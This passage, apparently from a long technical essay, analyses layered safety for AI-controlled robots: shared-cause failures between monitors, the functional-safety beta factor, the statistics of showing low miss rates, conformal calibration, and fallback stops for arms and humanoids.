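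Recent tests support using several layers. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always harmless, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The models often failed to understand their surroundings, so good values did not help. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figures are not rates to expect in a home. In tests on real robot arms, reported by Popular AI in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026), three AI policies explicitly refused only 22 of 300 hazardous requests, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

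Google DeepMind also combines training with other safeguards. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the lab's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Gemini Robotics 1.5, an earlier version, has a feature meant to stop the robot when people approach, which the paper describes as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Training and filtering can also overlap by stopping the same hazardous commands. The policy of the invented robot from the start proposed 100 hazardous commands, and the filter missed 8 of them. Suppose better training eliminates 60 of the 100. If those 60 are a random selection, the filter will miss about 3 of the remaining 40. But training may eliminate mainly the obvious hazards, which the filter would have caught anyway. In the worst case, all 8 misses remain, so the filter's miss rate rises to 20 percent and the training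 has prevented no accidents. A developer who retrains the policy therefore has to measure the filter's miss rate again.

### Seven approvals for an aisle that has changed

It worries Or more when every layer works and approves the action. He is the founder and chief executive of STATE16 and wrote his review under the company's name, so he may have a commercial interest in concluding that robots need a separate layer to authorise their actions. The review proposes a scheme but does not test it.

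He starts from the premise that a policy's confidence in an action is no evidence that the action is safe. Something outside the policy should therefore authorise each movement and record the proposed action, the estimated state, the evidence for that estimate, the constraints, the decision and the fallback. Each action must pass seven checks, which cover meaning, state, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, fallback and audit.

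The warehouse robot, which needs 0.95 metres to stop, shows how several layers can fail together. Suppose its map shows 3 metres of clear floor, but somebody has since left a pallet 0.8 metres ahead, where the camera cannot see it. The instruction is harmless, the stopping distance is well below 3 metres, and the site rules permit robots in the aisle. The decision arrives in time, the brakes are ready, and the audit record is complete. All six checks approve the movement, which would be safe if the aisle still matched the map.

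Only the check on the state can prevent the collision, by finding that the map is not reliable enough for this movement. As Or suggests, the system can calculate with the worst state that the evidence allows. If the map could be wrong by 2.2 metres, the reliable clearance is 0.8 metres and the physical check rejects the movement. But some component has to supply the 2.2-metre figure. A timestamp can show that a map is an hour old, but not that somebody moved a pallet a minute ago. If the state check also accepts the map as reliable, all seven checks approve the movement, which is a silent failure in Or's sense.

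As Or concedes, authorisation cannot guarantee safety when the robot observes too little of its surroundings. He also names results that would weaken his case, such as benchmarks in which low-level filters alone consistently prevented silent failures on many kinds of robot.

### When two monitors miss the same hazard

The stale map is a common-cause failure, meaning one fault or condition that defeats two or more safeguards at once. Such failures undermine the simplest calculation in favour of layers. Suppose one monitor misses 7.5 percent of hazards, as Safe-Guard did on familiar tasks, and another misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, the second misses a tenth of whatever the first lets through:

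0.075 × 0.10 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percent.

Of 10,000 hazards, 75 get past both monitors.

Now suppose that both monitors use the same camera, and that glare or a dirty lens blinds them in 3 percent of hazardous cases, while their overall miss rates remain 7.5 and 10 percent. Both then miss the same 300 of the 10,000 hazards. Among the other 9,700, the first misses 450 and the second 700, and if those misses are independent, about 450 × 700 / 9,700 ≈ 32 coincide. The joint misses total about 332, or 3.3 percent, more than four times the original estimate. Better networks cannot bring this rate below 3 percent, because the camera causes 300 of the 332 joint misses. If the makers measured the 7.5 and 10 percent rates with a clean lens, the camera failures add to those rates, and the monitors jointly miss about 3.7 percent of hazards.

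| How the misses coincide | Hazards that both monitors miss (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| Independently | 0.75 |
| Through a shared fault in 3 percent of cases | 3.3 |
| The second misses everything that the first misses | 7.5 |

Unfamiliar scenes can have the same effect even when nothing is broken. Safe-Guard missed 7.5 percent of hazards on familiar tasks and 38.5 percent of hazardous chunks on unseen ones. If two filters both had these rates, made independent errors within each kind of task, and met a tenth of their hazards in unseen tasks, each would miss 10.6 percent overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict that both would miss 1.1 percent of hazards. The correct figure is 2.0 percent, and three quarters of those shared misses would occur in unseen tasks.

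Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities also requires both layers to check for the same hazard. Kim and colleagues want the parts of a guardrail to have separate responsibilities, which broadens coverage but can leave each hazard with only one safeguard. In their example of a VLA-controlled arm, the policy produces no explicit plan, so the decision gate has nothing to check and the action gate becomes the main protection.

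Error rates also depend on how the monitors' verdicts are combined. If the robot stops whenever either monitor flags a hazard, false-alarm rates of 8 and 10 percent combine to about 17 percent when the alarms are independent. If it stops only when both flag one, false alarms nearly disappear, but a miss by either monitor lets the hazard through. The two monitors above would then miss almost 17 percent of hazards if their errors were independent, more than either would miss alone.

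*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested both rules on a pair of detectors, one for unfamiliar camera views and one for uncertainty in the policy's proposed actions. Requiring both to raise an alarm still predicted 91 percent of failures and gave far fewer false alarms. Requiring only one alarm caught more failures and did so sooner. The paper suggests this rule where a failure could endanger people. A good combination can therefore outperform either detector alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise found that combining detectors for erratic movement and for lack of task progress led to earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector.

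### The beta factor

Functional-safety engineers have long had to deal with shared failures in relays, valves and sensors. They use a number called beta (β), the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel too. If each of two channels fails dangerously at a rate λ, and the circuit compares them every T hours, the rate at which it loses both is approximately

((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ.

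The first term covers two separate failures between comparisons. The second covers a single cause that disables both channels. A comparison cannot detect this because the two signals still agree.

In the gate-switch example, β was 0 and the chance of losing both contacts within 20 years was about 1 in 6 million. With β = 2 percent and the same λ of one failure in a million hours, the second term is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the chance rises to about 1 in 290. The failure rate is still within the band for PL e, but almost all of it now comes from shared causes. Comparing the contacts more often would barely help. Adding a third contact of the same make would not help much, since the heat or vibration that welds two contacts may also weld the third.

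Engineers rarely have enough accident data to directly measure β, the fraction of failures that disable both channels through a shared cause. They estimate it from a checklist of precautions, and the usual values are between about 1 and 10 percent. The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 awards up to 100 points, including 20 for using different technologies in the two channels and 15 for separating their wiring. A design needs at least 65 points, and the standard's calculation then assumes a β of 2 percent.

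If we apply β loosely to the two monitors with the shared camera, it is 40 percent for the better one, since 300 of its 750 misses are shared. If only 2 percent of its misses were shared, the pair would miss about 0.9 percent of hazards, close to the ideal. But a designer cannot take the 2 percent from the checklist, which covers things such as voltage surges, dirt and temperature and gives no points for training two networks on different pictures. In addition, the standard's β describes parts that break, whereas most of a filter's misses are wrong judgements by working parts.

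### Parts borrowed from the policy

Some filters share parts of the policy's model as well as its camera. Safe-Guard reuses the policy's video model, and the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* uses the policy's attention to decide which object not to treat as an obstacle. Reuse can make a filter more accurate because the policy's internal activity contains information about what the robot is about to do. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads this activity in π0.5. On a physical stove task, it caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. With so few runs, the monitor's true performance could be anywhere from slightly better than chance to perfect.

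Kim and colleagues say that a guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the policy, because a blind spot in anything they share affects both. Yet the monitor in their own VLA example combines warning signs from the policy's output probabilities and attention with an independent check of the scene.

A sensible compromise would be to let borrowed signals add refusals but never cancel them. The policy's uncertainty might then slow the robot unnecessarily, but an error in its attention could not remove an object from the list of obstacles and leave that object unprotected. The rule would be hard to apply to Safe-Guard's predicted frames, which can err in either direction, without a second score that does not use them.

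Safeguards can also share a sensor or a set of rules. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a language model controls a humanoid, and a monitor checks whether the model obeys its safety rules. Both get the distance to the nearest person from the same depth camera. One rule limits the robot to 30 percent speed when somebody is within 1 metre. If the camera reads 1.2 metres when the person is 0.8 metres away, the model may keep the robot at full speed and the monitor will record that it complied. This arrangement is acceptable in a test of obedience but would be a poor way to protect people, and the researchers note that the camera is not safety-rated. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the planner and all three gates use the same written safety policy. This helps the planner avoid proposals that the gates would reject, but if the policy omits a hazard, neither the planner nor the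 gates will account for it.

### Separate sensors, processors and training data

Sensors that work on different principles usually provide the most useful separation. A second camera beside the first protects against a broken camera, but the same glare can blind both. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it works in darkness. Touch-sensitive skin on the arm works even when every view is blocked, but only after contact. The second sensor also has to measure the property that matters. Kim and colleagues suggest checking recognised objects against depth readings, which can reveal that a recognised object is not there. However, depth readings alone cannot show whether a container is glass or plastic, the confusion in their example.

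A separate processor and power supply protect against a crash, an overheated chip or a heavy workload that delays both programs. They don't prevent a wrong judgement, because the same network will give the same answer on another computer.

Separate training data is the least certain remedy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data, design choices and tests, so buying the policy from one supplier and the monitor from another does not make their errors independent. A safeguard that uses a different method is a safer choice. In Shan and colleagues' trials, geometric checks prevented most unintended contacts but few losses of grip, which Safe-Guard was much better at preventing. A scanner that cuts the motor's power is even more independent, because it uses neither a learned network nor the policy's cameras.

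Estimates of how often a robot's policy and its monitor err together are still largely guesswork. Kim and colleagues call for metrics of shared failure risk, and no published measurement for a deployed robot seems to exist. Measuring this for two monitors is simple in principle. A developer runs both on the same hazards and counts how many each misses alone and how many both miss. The 91 percent in the test of paired detectors does not measure this, because it counts failures that both flagged, and the dangerous failures are those that neither flagged.

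A monitor is needed only when the policy has already made a mistake. The developer could therefore compare the monitor's miss rate on hazards that the policy itself proposes with its miss rate on staged hazards of the same kind in the same scenes. A higher rate on the policy's own mistakes would suggest that the two share a weakness. Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on hazards they made by altering expert motion, so its 7.5 percent miss rate may understate how often it would miss the mistakes of the policy whose video model it borrows.

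## How low a learned filter's error rate can be shown to be

Safe-Guard missed 7.5 percent of the hazards in its main test. How often the robot would injure someone also depends on how often the policy proposes a hazardous action, how likely a person is to be within reach at that moment, and how likely the contact is to injure them. An engineer can estimate these factors and multiply them by the miss rate to get an injury rate. It is harder to show that the miss rate is low enough to keep the injury rate acceptable.

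### From missed hazards to injuries

Suppose a policy proposes one action chunk per second. Apart from the miss rate, every figure in this calculation is an assumption.

| Step | Value | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks proposed | one per second | 3,600 |
| Hazardous chunks | 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 |
| Hazardous chunks that the filter misses | 7.5% | 0.27 |
| Misses with a person exposed | 1% | 0.0027 |
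| Injuries | 10% | 0.00027 |

The result is one injury in about 3,700 hours, or five months of continuous operation. The filter would also refuse 8.1 percent of the 3,596 safe chunks each hour, which is about 290 needless refusals, or one every 12 seconds. In simulated trials by Shan and colleagues, a needless retreat took 1.4 seconds on average, so the robot would lose about seven minutes of every hour.

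Hazardous chunks may be more common than the assumed one in 1,000. Shan and colleagues replayed all 9,936 chunks that their policy had proposed in 400 simulated trials with an earlier version of Safe-Guard, and 178 of them (1.8 percent) were hazardous. However, their rules count even a grazing contact as a hazard, so the chance that a missed hazard injures someone may be lower.

Multiplying the figures also assumes that the filter misses hazards no more often when people are near. That assumption fails if a person's sleeve blocks the camera and makes a miss more likely. If a person were exposed in 20 percent of the misses instead of 1 percent, the robot would injure someone every 185 hours.

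Car makers use a similar chain. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that the standard's example relates the rate of a hazardous behaviour to the rate of harm through three probabilities: exposure, nobody being able to prevent the harm, and the harm having a given severity. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that each level of severity can have its own acceptable rate. A robot designer could therefore set one limit for bruises and a much lower one for lost fingers.

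Engineers can also start from an acceptable injury rate and calculate how often the filter may miss a hazard. If they accept one injury in a million hours, then under the other assumptions the filter may miss 0.001 hazards an hour. At 3.6 hazardous proposals an hour, it may miss only one in 3,600 of them, or 0.028 percent. That is 270 times lower than Safe-Guard's measured rate.

Betschinske and colleagues repeat a warning that the probabilities in such a chain can depend on the system itself, because its behaviour affects which situations it encounters. For example, a robot that stops needlessly every 12 seconds will probably attract people who want to help it, which raises their exposure.

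The injury rate of 0.00027 can't be compared with the limits in the table of performance levels, because those limits apply to the PFH of a safety function, which counts losses of protection whether or not anyone is nearby. The 0.27 missed hazards an hour are a closer counterpart to PFH, and they are 2,700 times the upper limit of the lowest level, PL a. This comparison is still loose, because a missed hazard lasts for one chunk, whereas a welded contact leaves people unprotected until someone finds it.

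### Three million hours without a failure

A test without failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. If failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester needs a test so long that a system failing at that rate would pass only 5 percent of the time:

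e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without a failure. One hundred robots running day and night complete 2,400 hours a day, so they would need 1,250 days, or almost three and a half years.

Betschinske and colleagues obtain the same formula from ISO 21448, whose example uses 67 percent confidence. That level would require 1.1 million hours, while 99 percent would require 4.6 million. The standard sets no minimum confidence, but Betschinske and colleagues regard lowering the confidence level without a good reason as a serious threat to the test's validity.

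Good robots will also often fail this test. A robot whose true failure rate is a third of the maximum allowed still has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in three million hours. After a failure, the tester can't keep testing until the average improves, because that would give bad robots extra chances to pass. A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs about 4.7 million hours.

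The robot system must stay unchanged throughout the test. Betschinske and colleagues note that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour considerably, so evidence from an earlier version may no longer apply. A developer who retrains the policy every few months would have to restart the test each time and would never complete it.

Testing the filter directly on hazards is faster. With *n* hazardous cases and a true miss rate of *p*, the probability of no misses is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which again gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To show that the filter misses fewer than one hazard in 3,600, a developer needs to test it on about 10,800 hazards without a miss.

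### What 613 hazardous cases can show

Safe-Guard missed 46 of the 613 hazards in Shan and colleagues' main test, a miss rate of 7.5 percent. The standard error of this rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.075 × 0.925/613) = 0.0106. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 5.4 to 9.6 percent. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small proportions, gives 5.7 to 9.9 percent. Even if Safe-Guard had caught all 613 hazards, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would be about 3/613 by the rule of three, or 0.49 percent, which is about 18 times the one-in-3,600 target.

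Both calculations treat the 613 cases as independent, but the test's 1,352 windows come from only 319 scenes and eight tasks. Two windows from the same scene share the lighting, the objects and much of the geometry, so if Safe-Guard misclassifies one, it will often misclassify the other. If the test contained only as much information as 319 independent hazards, the simple interval would widen to 4.6–10.4 percent.

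The hazards most likely to injure someone have been tested on far fewer cases. Shan and colleagues' 300-question benchmark includes seven cases in which a knife reaches a person's hand, and an earlier version of Safe-Guard caught all seven. A filter that misses 35 percent of such cases would still catch seven in a row about one time in twenty. On the real arm, accidents occurred in 6 of 60 staged runs with Safe-Guard, which is compatible with a true accident rate of about 5 to 20 percent.

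A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error within one source of test cases, and the choice of source affects the measured error rate more than sampling error does. The hazards in the main test came from altered expert motion. When Shan and colleagues replayed the policy's own proposals from 400 trials on familiar tasks, the same version of Safe-Guard missed 20.7 percent of the hazardous ones. On unseen tasks it missed 38.5 percent. Both rates are far outside the main test's interval. Testing on thousands more cases from the original generator would only have narrowed that interval around a rate that doesn't hold for the policy's own proposals.

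### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction seems to avoid this problem, because it turns a limited set of examples into a guarantee without assuming anything about how the network works. For example, the calibration that Mootz and colleagues used limits the miss rate to 5 percent if the threshold is the tenth-lowest risk score among 199 known hazards. This is because a new hazard is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions among the sorted scores, and only ten of those positions are below the threshold.

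Many failure detectors calibrate on successful runs instead, since these are easier to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a simple version that takes the highest score from each run. With 99 successful runs, the engineer sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores, so that a new successful run has at most a 5 percent chance of triggering an alarm. *SAFE* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) let the threshold vary during a run. This kind of guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

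Even a guarantee calibrated on hazards holds only on average. Suppose 95 percent of hazards are toppling bottles and 5 percent are knives near hands, and the filter misses 1 percent of the bottles and 80 percent of the knives. Its overall miss rate is 4.95 percent, so it meets a 5 percent bound while missing most of the knives. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 199 hazards, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 2.5 to 8 percent.

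The method also needs a lot of data. A bound of one in 3,600 requires at least 3,599 calibration hazards. With exactly that many, the threshold must be set at the lowest score among them, so a single hazard with an unusually low score could make the filter refuse nearly every action.

The argument about positions works only if the new hazard comes from the same distribution as the calibration hazards, and a new task usually breaks this condition. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on the damage. If *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any event, the permitted miss rate ε grows to

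ε + (N/(N + 1)) × (2*d* − *d*²),

where N is the number of calibration cases. For ε = 5 percent, N = 199 and *d* = 0.1, the bound rises to about 24 percent. This is a worst case, and a change of task that leaves the policy's errors as they were costs nothing. But a developer would need to know *d* for the new task, which requires data from that task.

The filter's own interventions also break the condition. Suppose an engineer collects hazards from an unfiltered robot, calibrates the threshold and switches the filter on. The arm now retreats after each refusal, and the policy proposes new chunks from positions it never reached before. The policy often proposes nearly the same movement again. In Shan and colleagues' replay, the 178 hazardous proposals occurred in only 105 trials. If a policy proposed a hazardous movement three times, and the filter had an independent 7.5 percent chance of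 missing it each time, the filter would miss it at least once 21 percent of the time.

Recalibrating on the filtered robot changes the threshold, which changes the robot's behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which concerns adaptive cruise control, concludes that using a calibrated value to alter the filter requires a fresh calibration or another bound.

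Control theorists have proposed adding a margin when the policy changes. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, so the next policy gets an offset that covers the largest shift its behaviour could cause. Calculating the offset requires a limit on how strongly the robot's surroundings react to a change of policy. Such a limit is plausible for a small controller but hard to justify for a VLA with billions of parameters working next to people. Other methods reweight the old calibration cases to resemble the new ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these methods have seen limited practical use because the weights are hard to calculate, especially for high-dimensional data such as camera images.

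A less ambitious remedy is to freeze the policy and the filter and test them together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with complete runs that start from the conditions the robot will meet in use. If 300 runs end without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of future runs will be safe. This deals with the feedback problem because the test runs include every refusal and retreat. But the calculation is still the rule of three, applied to runs instead of hours, so the method is no faster at showing that a failure rate is very low.

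### Failure signals in the motor commands

A measured error rate also depends on which policy the filter supervises. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested simple signals calculated from the commands alone, without cameras or access to the policy, on three policies that generate commands differently. VQ-BeT selects movements from a learned set of discrete codes, Diffusion Policy gradually refines random noise into a smooth path, and ACT produces chunks of continuous commands. The first two pushed a T-shaped block in a 2D simulation, and ACT passed a cube between two simulated arms with 14 joints in total.

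Gupta calculated each signal over a whole episode and measured how well it separated failed episodes from successful ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values below come from 100 episodes each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT. They include 95 percent intervals where Gupta gives them.

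| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) | 0.79 (0.69–0.88) | 0.91 (0.79–0.99) |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 0.88 (0.81–0.94) | 0.41 (0.30–0.54) | 0.69 (0.54–0.84) |
| Total variation in the commands | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Similarity of successive movements | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Share of slow variation in the motion | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
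| Violations of the speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Frequent reversals indicated failure in all three policies, presumably because a policy that has gone off course moves back and forth. Jerk indicated failure well for VQ-BeT, whose movements jump from one code to the next, but not for Diffusion Policy, which tends to fail smoothly. Speed violations were useless for ACT, which failed in 19 of 50 episodes, mostly by making movements that looked physically normal but did not accomplish the task.

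Gupta concludes that speed monitoring, the most common safety check in code for running VLAs, does not predict failure for any policy tested. This is slightly overstated, because speed's value of 0.69 for VQ-BeT equals the value for jerk in ACT, which Gupta treats as a moderate signal. The result also doesn't weaken the case for speed limits, which make contact less harmful whether or not speed predicts that the robot will drop the cube.

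Gupta reports AUROCs but no miss rates. Miss rates can be roughly estimated from AUROCs by assuming that the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 8 percent, an AUROC of 0.93 then corresponds to missing about a quarter of the failures, and 0.79 to missing about 60 percent. A developer who tested the reversal signal on VQ-BeT and then installed it on a diffusion policy could therefore miss more than twice as many failures as expected.

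The signals may look better in this study than they would in a filter. They summarise whole episodes, including the time after things had gone wrong, so some reversals may result from failure rather than warn of it. All the failures are task failures in simulation. Gupta acknowledges that differences between the tasks may also explain part of the contrast between ACT and the other two policies. OpenVLA and π0 remain untested.

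Gupta also enforced limits on position and speed and found no significant loss of task success. ACT's success rate fell from 62 to 56 percent. This drop could be due to chance, but 50 episodes per condition are too few to rule out a true loss of as much as 25 percentage points.

### Testing rare events on purpose

Supporters of learned filters can reply that testers can search for hazards in simulation, stage them on real robots, and collect records from every robot in service, rather than wait three million hours for hazards to occur by chance.

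Importance sampling is the main method for estimating a low error rate in simulation. Suppose a walking robot meets a high bump in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The tester puts the bump in half of the runs and counts each fall in those runs as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a fall. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is based on many more falls.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used this method on a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would have taken about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. The researchers trained a network to predict which terrain was risky and sampled that terrain more often. The original controller then failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs, compared with the roughly 43 failures expected from ordinary sampling.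 The method let them measure an improvement to 1.5 failures per 10,000 runs.

In reliability engineering, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities down to one in 100,000 on mathematical test problems, well below the one in 3,600 required of the filter. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. A robot arm's failures are likely to be spread out in this way, because slips, collisions and cuts have little in common.

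The test by He and colleagues on a real arm was much less precise. From 50 weighted trials of putting a banana on a plate, they estimated that the original policy failed 11.2 percent of the time and the improved system 3.7 percent (95 percent interval 1.3 to 6.6). A few trials carried most of the weight, so the 50 trials gave only about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers used the same risk network to choose the training scenes, switch between policies at run time, and select the test scenes. If the network misses some kind of failure, the improved system will be poorly prepared for it and the test will rarely include it. The researchers say that their results do not certify the robot for places with people.

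Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often each scene occurs in real use. The tester sets how often bumps occur in a simulator, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a person reaches across a workbench while the robot is holding a knife. The simulator must also model the physics correctly, and Ahmed and Begum's digital copy of a workspace did not always do so.

Staging hazards makes testing faster than waiting for them to occur. ISO 21448 allows a tester to measure how often a triggering situation occurs, measure separately how often the system fails in that situation, and multiply the results. If a hand enters the robot arm's path once in 100 hours, waiting for 10,800 such events would take over a million hours, but a laboratory could stage them with a dummy hand in weeks. Simulation is faster still. Shan and colleagues' setup produces about 1,000 labelled windows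 in two and a half hours, about 29 percent of them hazardous, so it could generate 10,800 hazards in about four days.

The main obstacle is therefore the realism of the staged hazards rather than the amount of data. They are not yet similar enough to the hazards the policy will produce. Safe-Guard's miss rate rose from 7.5 percent on altered expert motion to 20.7 percent on the policy's own proposals. Developers can reduce this gap by testing on the policy's own mistakes, but they then have to repeat the test whenever the policy changes.

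Records from robots in service show real scenes as often as they naturally occur, which neither simulation nor staging can do. They are best for measuring common events, such as how many hours a day people spend within the robot's reach. Near misses can help estimate how often rarer events happen. Betschinske and colleagues describe extreme value analysis, which fits a curve to the closest approaches on record and extends it to estimate how often contact will occur. In studies of driving, this method needed far less driving than waiting for collisions, and its results agreed with accident statistics but depended strongly on how the analysts measured closeness. With robots, a filter also does not record the harmful actions it fails to block. Someone has to find them with another sensor, such as a force sensor at the wrist, which will not register a burn from spilled coffee.

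Betschinske and colleagues graded ten ways to shorten road testing, including most of these. They found that all ten had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The grades are their own judgement, but their funder, a subsidiary of the car supplier Continental, would have gained from the opposite conclusion. Robots have one advantage over cars here, because staging a thousand encounters with a dummy hand is cheaper and safer than staging a thousand near-collisions on a motorway.

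These methods can support a more modest claim. To credit the filter with stopping nine hazards out of ten, a designer has to show a miss rate below 10 percent, and the 613 cases just about show this for familiar tasks and altered expert motion. Safe-Guard's results support about a fivefold reduction in hazards for the policy's own proposals, and less than a threefold reduction for unseen tasks. In the example at the start, a fivefold reduction would still leave about 0.7 missed hazards an hour.

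## What the robot does after a command is refused

Detecting a hazard prevents an injury only if the robot has something safer to do and enough time to do it. When Safe-Guard refuses a chunk of actions, the simulated arm backs away, which usually works because the arm is returning to where it has just been. A warehouse robot at full speed, an arm pressing on somebody's hand or a humanoid in mid-step may have no such simple safe option.

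### Time and distance to a stop

The warehouse robot in Or's example travels 0.75 metres while stopping from 1.2 metres per second. With a 0.20-metre margin, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor, but only 0.8 metres is reliably clear. If the filter let the command through and the robot then braked for the pallet, it would stop 5 centimetres short of the pallet if every figure were exact. On a dusty floor that reduced its braking from 1.6 to 1.2 metres per second squared, it would hit the pallet at about 0.5 metres per second.

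The stop takes one second, and each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 12 centimetres to the stopping distance. A 32-millisecond check like Safe-Guard's would add only 4 centimetres. If the filter approves a whole one-second chunk at once and the robot cannot interrupt it, the robot may travel another 1.2 metres before the next check, so it needs 2.15 metres of clear floor.

The table compares this robot with three other systems. PACS is a filter for robot arms, presented in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025). The humanoid is a Unitree G1, tested behind a light curtain at Siemens in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

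| System | Time between checks | Delay before braking | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | not specified | 250 ms | 750 ms |
| Arm with Safe-Guard, in simulation | about 1 s | 32 ms | not reported |
| Arm with PACS | 1 ms | 0.2 ms | 150–225 ms |
| Humanoid with a light curtain | 15–40 ms | 65–120 ms | 300–1,000 ms |

(The delays for the two arms cover only the filter's calculation. The stopping time for PACS assumes that the joints brake from their top speeds at the acceleration and jerk limits set in the experiments.)

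In every row that gives both figures, braking takes longer than the delay, so driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance more than a faster filter does. The warehouse robot needs 0.46 metres to stop at half speed, compared with 0.65 metres at its original speed with no delay.

Some tasks cannot be rescued, however early an alarm comes. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots every 8 or 10 steps and restarted them many times from each saved point. The robot either carried on or followed a recovery script to hold still, put down anything in the gripper, pull back and try again. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a point from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. Allowing the script as well raised this to 34, and the other 32 had no such point. Under other conditions, the script made success less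 likely. Success here means finishing the task in time, so a robot that could not succeed might still be able to stop safely.

### Five fallbacks and their dangers

Machinery standards define three categories of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brakes the robot under control and then removes power, and category 2 brakes the robot but keeps the power on to hold its position. A filter can also make the robot retreat, or change the command so that the robot keeps working.

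| Fallback | Works well when | Can cause harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Remove power at once | An arm with brakes stands on a bench | A gripper drops its load, or a humanoid falls |
| Brake, then remove power | The robot has room to stop | The controller has failed, or the braking is too hard |
| Hold position | The robot carries something heavy | The arm is pressing on somebody |
| Retreat | The way back is clear | Somebody has reached in behind the arm |
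| Change the command | A small detour avoids the hazard | The detour leads to another hazard, or to a situation the policy has never seen |

If an arm has clamped a person's hand against the bench, it has to back off or yield to a push, because stopping alone leaves the hand clamped. Locked brakes keep the arm where it is, and a controller that holds position pushes back when the person tries to lift the arm. At the hand stiffness given in ISO/TS 15066, an arm that stops after squeezing the hand by 2 millimetres keeps pressing with 150 newtons, above the 140-newton limit for lasting contact.

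A carried load can make hard braking dangerous. A joint that slows at 10 radians per second squared, the limit in the PACS experiments, decelerates a mug of coffee 0.7 metres away at 7 metres per second squared. That tilts the surface of the coffee by about 35 degrees and raises it almost 3 centimetres at one side of a mug 8 centimetres wide. A gentler stop would keep the coffee in the mug, but the arm would travel farther before stopping.

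Retreating also moves the arm. In Safe-Guard's longest retreat, a single joint can turn by 0.32 radians, which moves the gripper 22 centimetres if it is 0.7 metres from that joint. The retreat could hit another person who has reached in behind the gripper, so the filter has to check the retreat too.

### Humanoids and the loss of balance

Machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a walking humanoid falls over without power because its motors must keep correcting its balance. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. The top of a rigid rod 1.7 metres tall, toppling from upright, hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. This is only a rough guide because a humanoid folds up as it falls, but the speed is many times what the contact limits allow near a person's head.

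Controlled falling reduces impact. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a G1 that went limp had impact peaks above 400 newtons and higher accelerations and joint forces than one that controlled its fall. *SafeFall* (2025) reports that a learned falling policy lowered peak contact force by 68 percent in simulation, compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. Both policies are meant to protect the robot, which could still fall on a bystander.

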